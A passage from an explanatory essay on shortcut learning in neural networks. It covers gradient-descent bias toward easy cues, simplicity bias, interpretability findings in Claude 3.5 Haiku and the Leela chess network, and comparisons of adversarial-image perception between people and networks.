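In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, lightvector, reports finding the same weakness in other Go programs around 2020 or 2021, and blames the kind of solution that convolutional networks learn most readily. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead, but ring attacks beat it too. They suspect self-play training is responsible, since a program that plays only against itself has an opponent with the same blind spot. KataGo's main training run had moved to transformer networks by September 2026. The win rates above predate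 that change, but the vision transformer result suggests that a new architecture alone will not fix the weakness.

### Could many local rules be an algorithm?

Defenders of the rediscovery claim can reply that a bag of rules that is right in nearly every position is an algorithm carried out in parallel. Unrolling the programmer's loop for legal moves into separate checks would produce 1,036 small rules for particular squares, much like the neurons that Lin and colleagues found. A chip that adds numbers also consists of simple local operations, none of which looks like addition.

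The reply is strongest for legal moves, where the neurons cover most of the patterns that the loop would check. It is weaker for the colours of the discs, because the rule for A4 omits a condition that a correct update needs. Mistakes are also more common in some positions than in others. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that Othello-GPT predicts a legal move in 99.94% of positions overall but in 98.67% after a player has missed a turn, which the list of moves does not mark. The programmer's routine would be equally reliable throughout the game, but in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58.

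To settle the question, researchers could try to generate the network's rules from one short template, shifted and rotated to fit each part of the board. Singh and colleagues replaced neurons with rules, but fitted each rule separately. If rules from a single template could replace the neurons without reducing the network's accuracy, the network could fairly be said to have learned the programmer's algorithm in parallel form. If the replacement needed hundreds of unrelated exceptions, "bag of heuristics" would be the better description.

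The test positions would have to include ones chosen to make the network fail, as in the attacks on KataGo. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests networks trained on game records this way, using sequences of legal moves chosen to make the network predict an illegal one. Such a search should find no errors if the network has learned an algorithm for the whole game. If it has learned a collection of rules that covers only common positions, the search should find errors in positions the rules don't cover.

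## Why training favours the easier cue

Training naturally produces rules that work in common positions and fail in rare ones, like those of the board-game networks. It adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the correct labels. The loss does not depend on how the network reached an answer. Using a hospital token, a patch of fur or an object's outline reduces the loss if that cue predicts the label, and using a stage the designer intended does not in itself reduce it further.

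This explains why a network may use an unintended cue, but not why it would prefer one that predicts the label less well. That preference arises largely because gradient descent, the usual training method, learns some cues sooner than others. Gradient descent changes each weight (adjustable value) in proportion to that weight's effect on the loss.

### Two cues in a logistic regression

Logistic regression is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and each example has two features. The shortcut x₁ has size 3, and its sign matches the label in 90% of examples. The intended feature x₂ has size 0.3, and its sign always matches the label. The model computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts the label from the sign of s. The loss on one example is ln(1 + e^(−y·s)).

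When both weights are zero, a gradient step of size 1 sets each weight to half the average of y times its feature:

w₁ = ½ · 3 · (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.2

w₂ = ½ · 0.3 · 1 = 0.15

The shortcut now contributes 1.2 × 3 = 3.6 to the score, while the intended feature contributes 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045. The model therefore misclassifies the 10% of examples in which the two features disagree. A larger feature makes its weight grow faster and is then multiplied by that larger weight, so its size affects the score twice.

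The misclassified examples now cause most of the remaining loss, so further steps reduce the shortcut's weight and increase the other weight. The table continues the calculation with the same step size.

| Steps | Shortcut's contribution | Intended feature's contribution | Average loss | Conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 0.045 | 0.38 | Wrong |
| 100 | 1.45 | 1.31 | 0.13 | Wrong |
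| 1,000 | 1.13 | 3.87 | 0.012 | Right |
| 10,000 | 1.10 | 6.27 | 0.0011 | Right |
| 1,000,000 | 1.10 | 10.90 | 0.00001 | Right |

The examples are separable, meaning some choice of weights classifies them all correctly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the weights then gradually turn towards the max-margin solution, which leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Here that solution ignores the shortcut, because any weight on it would bring the conflicting examples closer to the boundary.

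But the shortcut's contribution never falls to zero. It settles at ½ ln 9, or about 1.10, where the pull of the 90% of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label balances the pull of the 10% in which it doesn't. Its relative importance shrinks only because the other contribution keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues found the same contrast in general, with the loss falling as 1/t after t steps while the distance from the max-margin solution usually falls only as 1/ln t. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analysed almost this example and showed that the shortcut fades more slowly the more often it agrees with the label.

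Stopping before about 110 steps therefore leaves a model that gets every conflicting example wrong. By 1,000 steps training accuracy is perfect, but the shortcut can still cause errors on new pictures. If the intended feature appears at a quarter of its usual size, it contributes 0.97 and a conflicting shortcut outweighs it. After 10,000 steps it would contribute 1.57 and outweigh the shortcut. Progress towards that point is slow because the changes at each step shrink along with the loss. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that taking larger steps as the loss falls can speed this up considerably, at least for linear models with a closely related loss.

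### Why longer training may not help

The example has only two features, so the model must learn the intended feature to handle the exceptions. With real data, it can instead memorise the exceptions using irrelevant details.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 features each. One feature was a shortcut of size 10 that agreed with the label 90% of the time, another was the intended feature, of size 1, that always agreed, and the other 298 were random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly, with a loss of about a billionth. Its accuracy was below 40% on new examples in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

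The model used the shortcut to fit most training examples and noise to fit the rest. This solution needs smaller weights than relying on the intended feature, so it has a wider margin. Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin solution favours the shortcut when the shortcut fails on few examples, there are many noise features and the shortcut is large enough. Under these conditions, more training brings the model closer to that solution.

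Nagarajan and colleagues describe a related effect in image data. Separating a large set of images takes larger weights than separating a small one, so a network can keep its weights smaller by using the background for the many typical images and the object only for the few exceptions. Long training removes a shortcut only if the max-margin solution doesn't use it.

### Simplicity bias

A cue can also be easy to learn because the rule for using it is simple. Training's tendency to find simple rules is called simplicity bias, and researchers had often credited it with helping networks do well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested its disadvantages in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A simple feature needs one cut, between low and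 high values, while a "5-slab" feature needs four because the two classes alternate in five bands.

In one dataset, a single simple feature and 49 more complex "5-slab" features each predicted the label perfectly. To see which a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled feature values between examples. The network's accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature, but its answers didn't change when they shuffled all 49 others at once. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

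The result also held for pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, relied entirely on the digit. Yet one of them, GoogLeNet, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on that task alone.

In another experiment, the simple feature predicted only 95% of the labels, while every complex feature predicted all of them. Networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. Their training accuracy was 98% to nearly 100%, so they had apparently memorised many of the exceptions, as in the experiment by Puli and colleagues. Combining several networks or using adversarial training did not make them use the complex features.

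Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer learns the simple feature almost exclusively. The proof assumes a particular artificial dataset, small random starting weights and a short period of training. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gave a more general definition of simplicity bias, but also for one hidden layer. Nobody can count the pieces of the boundary for "outline" or "fur" in ordinary photographs, so the claim that shortcuts win there because they are simpler is a plausible extension of these results.

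### What happens to the cue that loses

An unused feature may still be readable inside the network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained probes on networks that had learned to classify artificial pictures by shape, colour or texture. Probes could read all three features even from untrained networks, with colour the easiest and texture the hardest. Training made the feature that determined the label easier to read and the others harder, though probe accuracy for the others usually stayed well above chance.

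When two features predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured the one that was easier to read from the untrained network. They preferred colour to shape, and shape to texture. Cue-conflict tests on networks trained on ImageNet found the opposite preference between shape and texture, so texture is not the easier cue in every dataset. In AlexNet, when colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, training made shape harder to read than it had been in the untrained network.

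Their other experiment used strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string held an easy cue, which a network could read with a weighted sum. The other half held a hard cue, which depended on a combination of digits that no weighted sum can detect. A small network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard cue matched it 90% of the time. Probes could read the easy cue even when it was useless, but they could read the hard cue reliably only when the network used it.

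If even an untrained network partly encodes the output of an engineered stage, such as a shape, the trained network may contain that output without using it. A stage that requires a difficult combination of inputs may never develop if an easier cue is good enough. The experiment on binary strings used a five-layer network and only 256 training examples, so it does not show how often this happens in large models.

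### How predictive and how available

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a cue. Its predictivity is how often it gives the right label. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it, for example because it is large or needs little processing. They measure shortcut bias as

shortcut bias = the network's reliance on the shortcut − the best possible classifier's reliance on it.

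The subtraction matters because even an ideal classifier should give an imperfect cue some weight if the intended feature is imperfect too.

In their artificial data, the intended feature was right 90% of the time. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time but 64 times as large, networks relied on it too much, and deeper networks relied on it more. Linear models showed little bias, which seems to contradict the logistic regression above. However, a linear model can compensate for a feature's size if it trains for long enough, and these data had no separate noise features for memorising exceptions.

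Hermann and colleagues support the result with a proof that availability bias occurs in two-layer networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, but not in two-layer linear networks. The proof assumes very wide networks and tightly clustered data, and approximates part of the calculation.

They found the same bias in pictures. ResNet-18 had to classify images by the colours of a circle and a square, and it favoured the larger object even when the smaller one was more predictive. They then used photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the "wrong" background fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the bird raised that accuracy, as did removing patches or colour from the background.

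### Shortcuts as the fastest patterns to learn

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain availability with the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The NTK measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. If many pictures share a watery background, a step on any of them moves the output for all in the same direction, so the network learns that pattern quickly.

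The NTK's eigenfunctions are patterns of output across the examples that training learns independently of one another, each at a speed given by its eigenvalue λ. If the kernel stays fixed and the loss is the squared error, the error in a pattern after time t is

e^(−ηλt) × its initial error,

where η is the step size. Suppose that one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another. By the time the fast one's error has fallen to 1%, the slow one's is still at 63%. In the logistic regression example, the top eigenfunction is almost identical to the shortcut, and its eigenvalue is about 280 times the other.

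Lim and colleagues prove their main results for linear networks and data that form round clusters, with most examples in clusters that share the shortcut. Directions that point towards large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. They can also dominate after training has finished. For clusters whose centres lie at right angles to one another, the final weight for a cluster is

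share × distance / (average variance + share × distance²),

where "share" is the fraction of examples in the cluster, "distance" is how far its centre lies from zero, and "average variance" is how widely examples scatter around their centres. With a distance of 1 and a variance of 0.5, a cluster with 90% of the examples gets a weight of 0.64 and one with 10% gets 0.17. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91. The majority therefore dominates the final network only if the examples within each cluster vary a lot.

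Puli and colleagues proposed reducing shortcut learning with a loss that encourages equal margins on all examples, and it did so in their image and language tests. Lim and colleagues show that when such a penalty is very strong, a linear network ends up with the squared-error solution, which can still favour the shortcut. The two results are compatible. In Puli and colleagues' artificial data, the intended feature had exactly the same size in every example, so a model could achieve equal margins by using it alone, which isn't possible with scattered clusters.

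Lim and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 pretrained on other images. On bird photographs and celebrity portraits, labels based on the shortcut matched the top eigenfunctions better than the true labels did. But the researchers chose the shortcut labels by hand after looking at the network's predictions, so this is weaker evidence than a test with labels fixed in advance.

### Training as a game between examples

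Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, model how the competition develops during training. Each training example is a player with two strategies. It can mainly strengthen either a part of the network that detects the intended feature or a part that detects the shortcut. A strategy's payoff is the resulting fall in that example's own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and examples occasionally switch strategies at random.

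The model predicts that the examples will all end up with the shortcut strategy if every training step uses all of them, but with the intended strategy if each step uses a small random batch. A rare strategy has almost no influence on the average over all examples, but it has more in the few small batches where it appears. Once the network has largely learned the shortcut, strengthening it further brings little benefit, so the intended strategy can spread.

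These predictions depend on strong assumptions. The two parts of the network must already exist and share no neurons, and each example must have exactly one shortcut and one intended feature. The prediction for small batches also requires that the intended strategy would give better results than the shortcut if used universally. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage can disappear as the network memorises noise, and that early learning of a shortcut can be hard to reverse.

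One experiment used handwritten digits whose colour usually indicated the label. Training with batches of 128 gave 98.06% accuracy, compared with 97.10% for training on all the examples at once. Colour still helped predict the label in this test, so the difference is weak evidence of how much each network relied on it. The networks' internal values are more relevant. They separated the images mainly by digit after small-batch training and mainly by colour after full-batch training. But small batches also allow many more weight updates per pass through the data, which could have the same effect.

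Small batches are not enough to fix the problem. Shah and colleagues trained their networks with small batches too, and the networks still ignored the complex features completely.

### What makes the intended stage more likely

The evidence is strongest for changing the training data so that the shortcut stops predicting the label. In the logistic regression, if the shortcut agrees with the label only half the time, its weight after the first step is exactly zero. Nagarajan and colleagues tested this in real networks by making two copies of every image, one with an added cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The networks relied more on the cue, although the larger dataset contained no new pictures. The experiment that tied JPEG settings to ImageNet categories supports the same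 conclusion.

Balancing the data requires knowing what the shortcut is, and it may not be enough. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a preference for simplicity can harm performance on some groups just because they are harder to learn, even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut.

Good experimental evidence also supports augmentation, which means randomly altering the training examples, but only against cues that the alterations disrupt. Modern training recipes, for instance, made some but not all image networks more sensitive to shape. Other alterations can make the problem worse. When Li and colleagues added random noise to their coloured digits, the networks relied more on colour, probably because the noise obscured the digits more than the colours.

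Designers can also make the intended feature more available, as one token per digit may do for column-by-column addition.

The evidence on pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general dataset, is mixed. Pretraining can make useful features available before the network trains on its final task, which may be why BERT did somewhat better than older networks on sentences where word overlap was misleading. But Hermann and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet were still sensitive to backgrounds. Hermann and Lampinen add that pretraining may suppress features that a later task needs.

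The evidence that scale helps is the weakest. Large vision models tend to use shape more than early CNNs did, but they also differ in their data and training methods. In the controlled experiments, larger networks did no better. Greater depth increased shortcut bias, and a network with 2,000 hidden units still used one simple feature and ignored 249 complex ones. Those networks were tiny by current standards, and all learned from narrow artificial datasets. To isolate the effect of scale, researchers would have to train models of very different sizes on the same varied data, with both cues present and sometimes in conflict.

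## How often networks do without the engineered stages

Training can favour an easy cue over an engineered stage, but the experiments on photographs, sentence pairs, sums and board games do not show how often this happens. Estimating that would require a representative sample of tasks and networks. Researchers chose these cases because they were convenient to study or because they expected to find something interesting.

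How often networks do without the engineered stages also depends on what one counts. Suppose ten networks each perform a task for which an engineer would build four stages, and each network lacks one. The frequency is then 25% if one counts stages and 100% if one counts networks that lack a stage. One could also count inputs, because a network may use a stage on some inputs but not others.

### What the existing counts measure

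Some studies have counted a result across several datasets, models or training runs.

| Result | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| A network that saw only the hypothesis beat the commonest label | 6 of 10 inference datasets | A cue in the data |
| A language model that saw only the answer options beat the commonest answer | 11 of 12 pairings of a model with a question set | A cue in the data |
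| Similarity between images depended more on the medical centre than on the type of cancer | 9 of 10 pathology models | A cue that the network encodes |
| BERT got at most 4% of non-entailed passive sentences right | 100 of 100 training runs | A failure |
| Small transformers that added accurately used the three-state carry | 27 of 27 networks | A stage that is present |

Only the last row is a count involving a stage. It covers one kind of task and leaves out 17 networks that made more mistakes. The 100 runs of BERT shared a starting network and training data, so they are closer to one case repeated than to 100 cases. The mirage scores and the differences between medical, satellite and everyday pictures also concern cues. Combining these figures would not give the share of stages that networks lack, because their denominators are different kinds of things.

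### Selection on both sides

Selective publication can make networks seem to do without an engineered stage more or less often than they really do. Suppose researchers examine 100 cases, and the network uses the stage in 60 of them and does without it in 40. If they publish half of the cases without the stage and a quarter of the cases with it, readers will see 20 without it and 15 with it, so the stage will seem to be missing 57% of the time instead of 40%. If they favor cases with the stage instead, and the two rates are reversed, readers will see 10 without it and 30 with it, so it will seem to be missing only 25% of the time.

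Both preferences are plausible. A Go program that loses to an amateur's trick makes a striking paper, and so does a tidy mechanism inside a network. A failed search for a stage is harder to publish because the researchers may have used the wrong probe.

Tests built to expose a weakness, like HANS and the attacks on KataGo, are good at showing that it exists, but they exaggerate how often it matters. Researchers who study mechanisms have the opposite problem, because they look for stages they can already name and would much more easily miss a method that no engineer has thought of. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, say that they knew what reasoning to look for because people know how to build chess programs by hand.

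### Two-step recall in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found two paths for addition also provides some of the best evidence for an engineered stage inside a commercial language model. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it completed this with "Austin". A designer would use two look-ups, one to find the state that contains Dallas and one to find that state's capital, but the model could also have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

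The researchers found groups of internal features for Dallas, for Texas, for capitals and for saying "Austin". When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they suppressed the features for "capital", the features for naming a capital weakened, while the Texas features hardly changed. They then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, noted which features represented California, and replaced the Texas features in the original run with them. The model answered "Sacramento".

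The swap is strong evidence because it produced a specific new answer. Damage to the network might have made "Austin" less likely, but it would hardly have produced the capital of California. The model must have a step that takes a state and returns its capital. Swapping in places that are not US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention, so the step may work less smoothly for them.

Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from the Dallas features to the "Austin" features, which add to the effect of the two-step route. They report parallel routes of this kind in almost every prompt they investigated. A survey that recorded only whether a stage was present would therefore miss how much of the answer depends on it.

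Their statement that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts is easy to misread as a frequency of engineered stages. It measures how often the method worked. Let q be the share of prompts that researchers can explain, and s the share of those in which the model uses the engineered stages. The share for all prompts then lies between

q·s and q·s + (1 − q).

With q = 0.25, the share of all prompts that show the stages could be anywhere from 25% to 100% even if every explained prompt shows them, and from 0% to 75% if none does.

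Lindsey and colleagues' work on poetry also leaves it unclear how often the model does without planning. In about half of the poems they examined, the researchers found that before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model activated features for a word that could end it, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When they suppressed that word, the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit" instead. In the other half of the poems, either the model did not plan or their tool had no feature for the planned word.

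### Look-ahead in a chess network

Like KataGo, the chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with a search through possible moves. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search, so that it picked each move in a single pass through its 15 layers. They wanted to know whether it analyzes future moves, as a hand-built program would, or evaluates only the current position.

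The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move. They discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, to exclude those that simple rules might solve. They also discarded the puzzles that Leela itself got wrong, because they would not have known which line of play to look for. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained.

In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as a move. The network keeps a separate vector for each square, so if it looks ahead, the vector for h4 should affect its choice of the first move.

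To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they ran Leela on the original position while replacing one square's vector with that square's vector from the altered copy. Replacing the vector of the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing that of the most sensitive of the 61 unrelated squares in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by an average of only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

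They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Cutting that one connection lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, while cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. When the researchers stopped the relevant heads from passing on the consequences of the third move, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

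Together, these results are good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. They do not show the full procedure, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers alternatives and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

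The result is weak evidence about how common look-ahead is, even in this network. The puzzles were a small and unusual selection. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the first two moves landed on the same square, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the squares differed. Leela was also trained on the results of a search program, so its training labels, unlike those of most networks, already reflected the consequences of future moves.

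### Solutions that the final layer overrides

In many puzzles, an intermediate layer of the same network ranks the winning move first, but the final output does not. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) showed this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by reading a choice of move from each layer, skipping the contribution of all later layers. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. Forgotten puzzles made up 27% of the combined set, which excludes puzzles that no layer solved.

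Look-ahead seemed to work in the forgotten puzzles too. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and cutting the same attention connection made the correct move less likely. But the winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. When they shifted the network's internal values to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. However, the shifted network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the shift did more than uncover answers the network had already found. The final layer still makes the network stronger overall. In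 a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2,268, compared with 1,670 for the version without the last layer.

Someone who saw only the moves would probably conclude that the network had not looked far enough ahead in the forgotten puzzles. Counting each wrong answer as evidence of a missing stage can therefore make stages seem rarer than they are.

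### Is the comparison with people fair?

Claims that networks use non-human strategies often start from a mistake that no person would make. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that such a mistake need not reveal a missing ability. Cognitive scientists distinguish what a system knows (competence) from what it does in a particular situation (performance). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an object that floats without support. They know something about gravity but lack the motor control to show it.

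A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore taught one chimpanzee sign language, and it learned some words and short phrases but not its grammar.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons with machines fairer:

- Give the machine human limits. A network receives fine detail that the human eye blurs. When researchers placed a model of the retina in front of the networks they were attacking, the changes needed to turn a cat into a dog also made it look more like a dog to people.
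- Give people the machine's limits. An image classifier has to choose one of its labels even for a meaningless pattern, whereas a person can say that it shows nothing.
- Adapt the task to each of them. People can recognise an object from a small patch until the patch reaches a critical size, and then suddenly fail. Networks declined gradually on the same patches, but experimenters had selected those patches by testing people. With patches selected by testing networks, the networks showed a sudden drop too.

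None of the three explanations accounts for one difference between networks and people. Nine CNNs learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Human eyesight can't explain this, because people find the task easy. A restricted set of answers can't explain it either, because people and networks had the same two options.

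Firestone's argument is less convincing for texture. Firestone concludes from the CNNs trained on stylised pictures that networks could use shape but did not until their training required it. But those CNNs learned from different pictures, so they do not show that the original networks could already use shape. The babies, by contrast, needed no extra training. The probes that decode shape from networks trained on ordinary photographs are better evidence of a hidden ability.

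### People's responses to adversarial images

If people respond to adversarial images as networks do, the networks' mistakes are less alien than they seem. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this in eight experiments in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. In the first, 200 people saw 48 patterns that an algorithm had evolved until AlexNet confidently classified them as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Given AlexNet's label and one other label from the set, people picked AlexNet's 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Zhou and Firestone reported that when people could choose from all 48 labels, 88% of them agreed with AlexNet more often than chance.

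Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that agreement was weaker than the 88% figure suggests. Anyone who matched the network on at least two of the 48 pictures counted as agreeing, as did half of those who matched it on exactly one. Someone guessing every time would have a 26% chance of matching at least two pictures and a 37% chance of matching exactly one, so a group of guessers would score about 45% (26 + 37/2). The average agreement was 10%, compared with 2% for guessing.

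Dujmović and colleagues also changed the labels people could choose from. AlexNet classified one pattern, a bright orange curve, as a volcano. People had to choose between "volcano" and three other things that can have such a curve: a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Across ten patterns with competing labels like these, people agreed with AlexNet 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random labels, they agreed 49.8% of the time. They had apparently used colour and rough shape to rule out unlikely answers, whereas AlexNet was over 99% confident in one label out of 1,000.

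In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether the faint changes used in adversarial examples also affect people. They showed people two versions of the same photograph, for instance of an omelette, with one altered to make networks see a cat and the other to make them see a truck. People had unlimited time to decide which looked more like a cat. Even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, people chose the version the networks would choose in 52% of trials. A network not used to make the pictures did so in 85.3%.

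The 2-point effect is statistically reliable and grew when the researchers made larger changes, so people do respond to these signals. But the network's preference was more than 35 points above chance, so the signals influence its answers far more than people's. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes adversarial examples to a related mismatch, arguing that the set of inputs a network accepts as belonging to a category varies in vastly more dimensions than the set a person would accept.

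Training networks to resist small changes to images does not remove the difference between how they and people categorize them. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of adversarially trained networks labelled differently. One network might confidently label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network's labels matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to separate it from another network.

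That figure sounds worse than it is. Each picture was designed to make two networks disagree, so a person's answer always matched exactly one of them. The average over the four networks therefore had to be about 50%, and the experiment could show only that none of them was consistently closer to people than its rivals. A more informative comparison uses 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The gap is clear, but it comes from pictures designed to be contentious, and it measures agreement about labels, not which stages the networks lack.

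### Real patterns, artifacts and human shortcuts

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) raises a different objection, that features people cannot see may still be good evidence. Buckner connects this to a puzzle set by Nelson Goodman. All emeralds examined so far are green, but they also fit the rule "green if examined before some future date, and otherwise blue". We cannot decide from the observations alone which rule to extend to new cases. A network and a person may likewise extract different rules from the same photographs, and both rules may predict the labels well.

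Buckner argues that some predictive features may be real patterns that only a network can detect, that others may be artifacts, and that researchers need a theory to tell the two apart. A lens flare, for example, can help predict where the sun is, but it comes from the camera's optics, not the scene. The compression traces that helped networks name objects are clearly artifacts, whereas a faint pattern in an animal's fur might be real. This distinction concerns whether a network is wrong to rely on a feature. Even a network that recognises a dog from a real pattern in its fur may have no stage that assembles the dog's parts.

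Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, adds that critics often compare networks with an idealised person. Real people take shortcuts too. Players of the video game *Fallout 4* found that they could earn points by building and dismantling statues, and some did this for twelve hours at a stretch. Observers blamed the game's design rather than the players' understanding of it. The workers who wrote "nobody" to produce quick contradictions for SNLI responded to their incentives in much the same way.

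People's explanations can be unreliable too. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers ask someone to choose an option, secretly hand over a different one and ask why they chose it. Most people give reasons for the option they did not choose, often without noticing the switch. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of a carry it had not used therefore does not prove that its arithmetic is non-human.

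These examples are a good reason not to treat every shortcut as non-human, but they are weaker support for the claim that networks rediscover the engineered stages. The *Fallout* players could also play the game as its designers intended, and the SNLI workers could understand their own sentences. A network that has learned a shortcut may not have another method, and people's use of similar shortcuts cannot show whether it does.

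### What a fair survey would need

Behaviour alone cannot settle how often stages are missing, because a network can succeed without a stage or fail despite having it. Claude 3.5 Haiku would answer "Austin" whether it looked up the state first or had memorised the answer, and Leela can fail a puzzle after finding the solution. Even success at a task that seems to need a certain mechanism does not prove that the network uses it. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) show that feedback, meaning connections from later stages of processing back to earlier ones, might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks that earlier researchers had thought required it.

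A fair survey would start with a long list of tasks that people use networks for and sample from it at random. Before anyone looked inside the networks, engineers would write down the stages they would build for each task. They would have to allow for more than one design, because someone who searched only for the school method of addition, for instance, would miss the three-state carry that chip designers use.

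Researchers would then test each stage with an intervention and a control, both on ordinary inputs and on inputs designed to expose shortcuts. In the best tests, they would predict a specific new answer, as in the swap from Texas to California. They would also measure how much of the answer depends on the stage, since a network can use several routes to an answer at once. They would publish every result, including unresolved cases.

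Those unresolved cases would probably limit the survey more than its size. Suppose that researchers test one stage in each of 100 randomly chosen tasks, find that the network uses it in 40, establish that it does not in 25, and cannot decide in 35. The share of stages in use within the sample is then somewhere between 40% and 75%. Sampling error for a share near one half is about

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.098,

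or 10 percentage points either way. Testing 400 tasks would halve that error, but if the same proportion stayed undecided, the 35-point range would remain.
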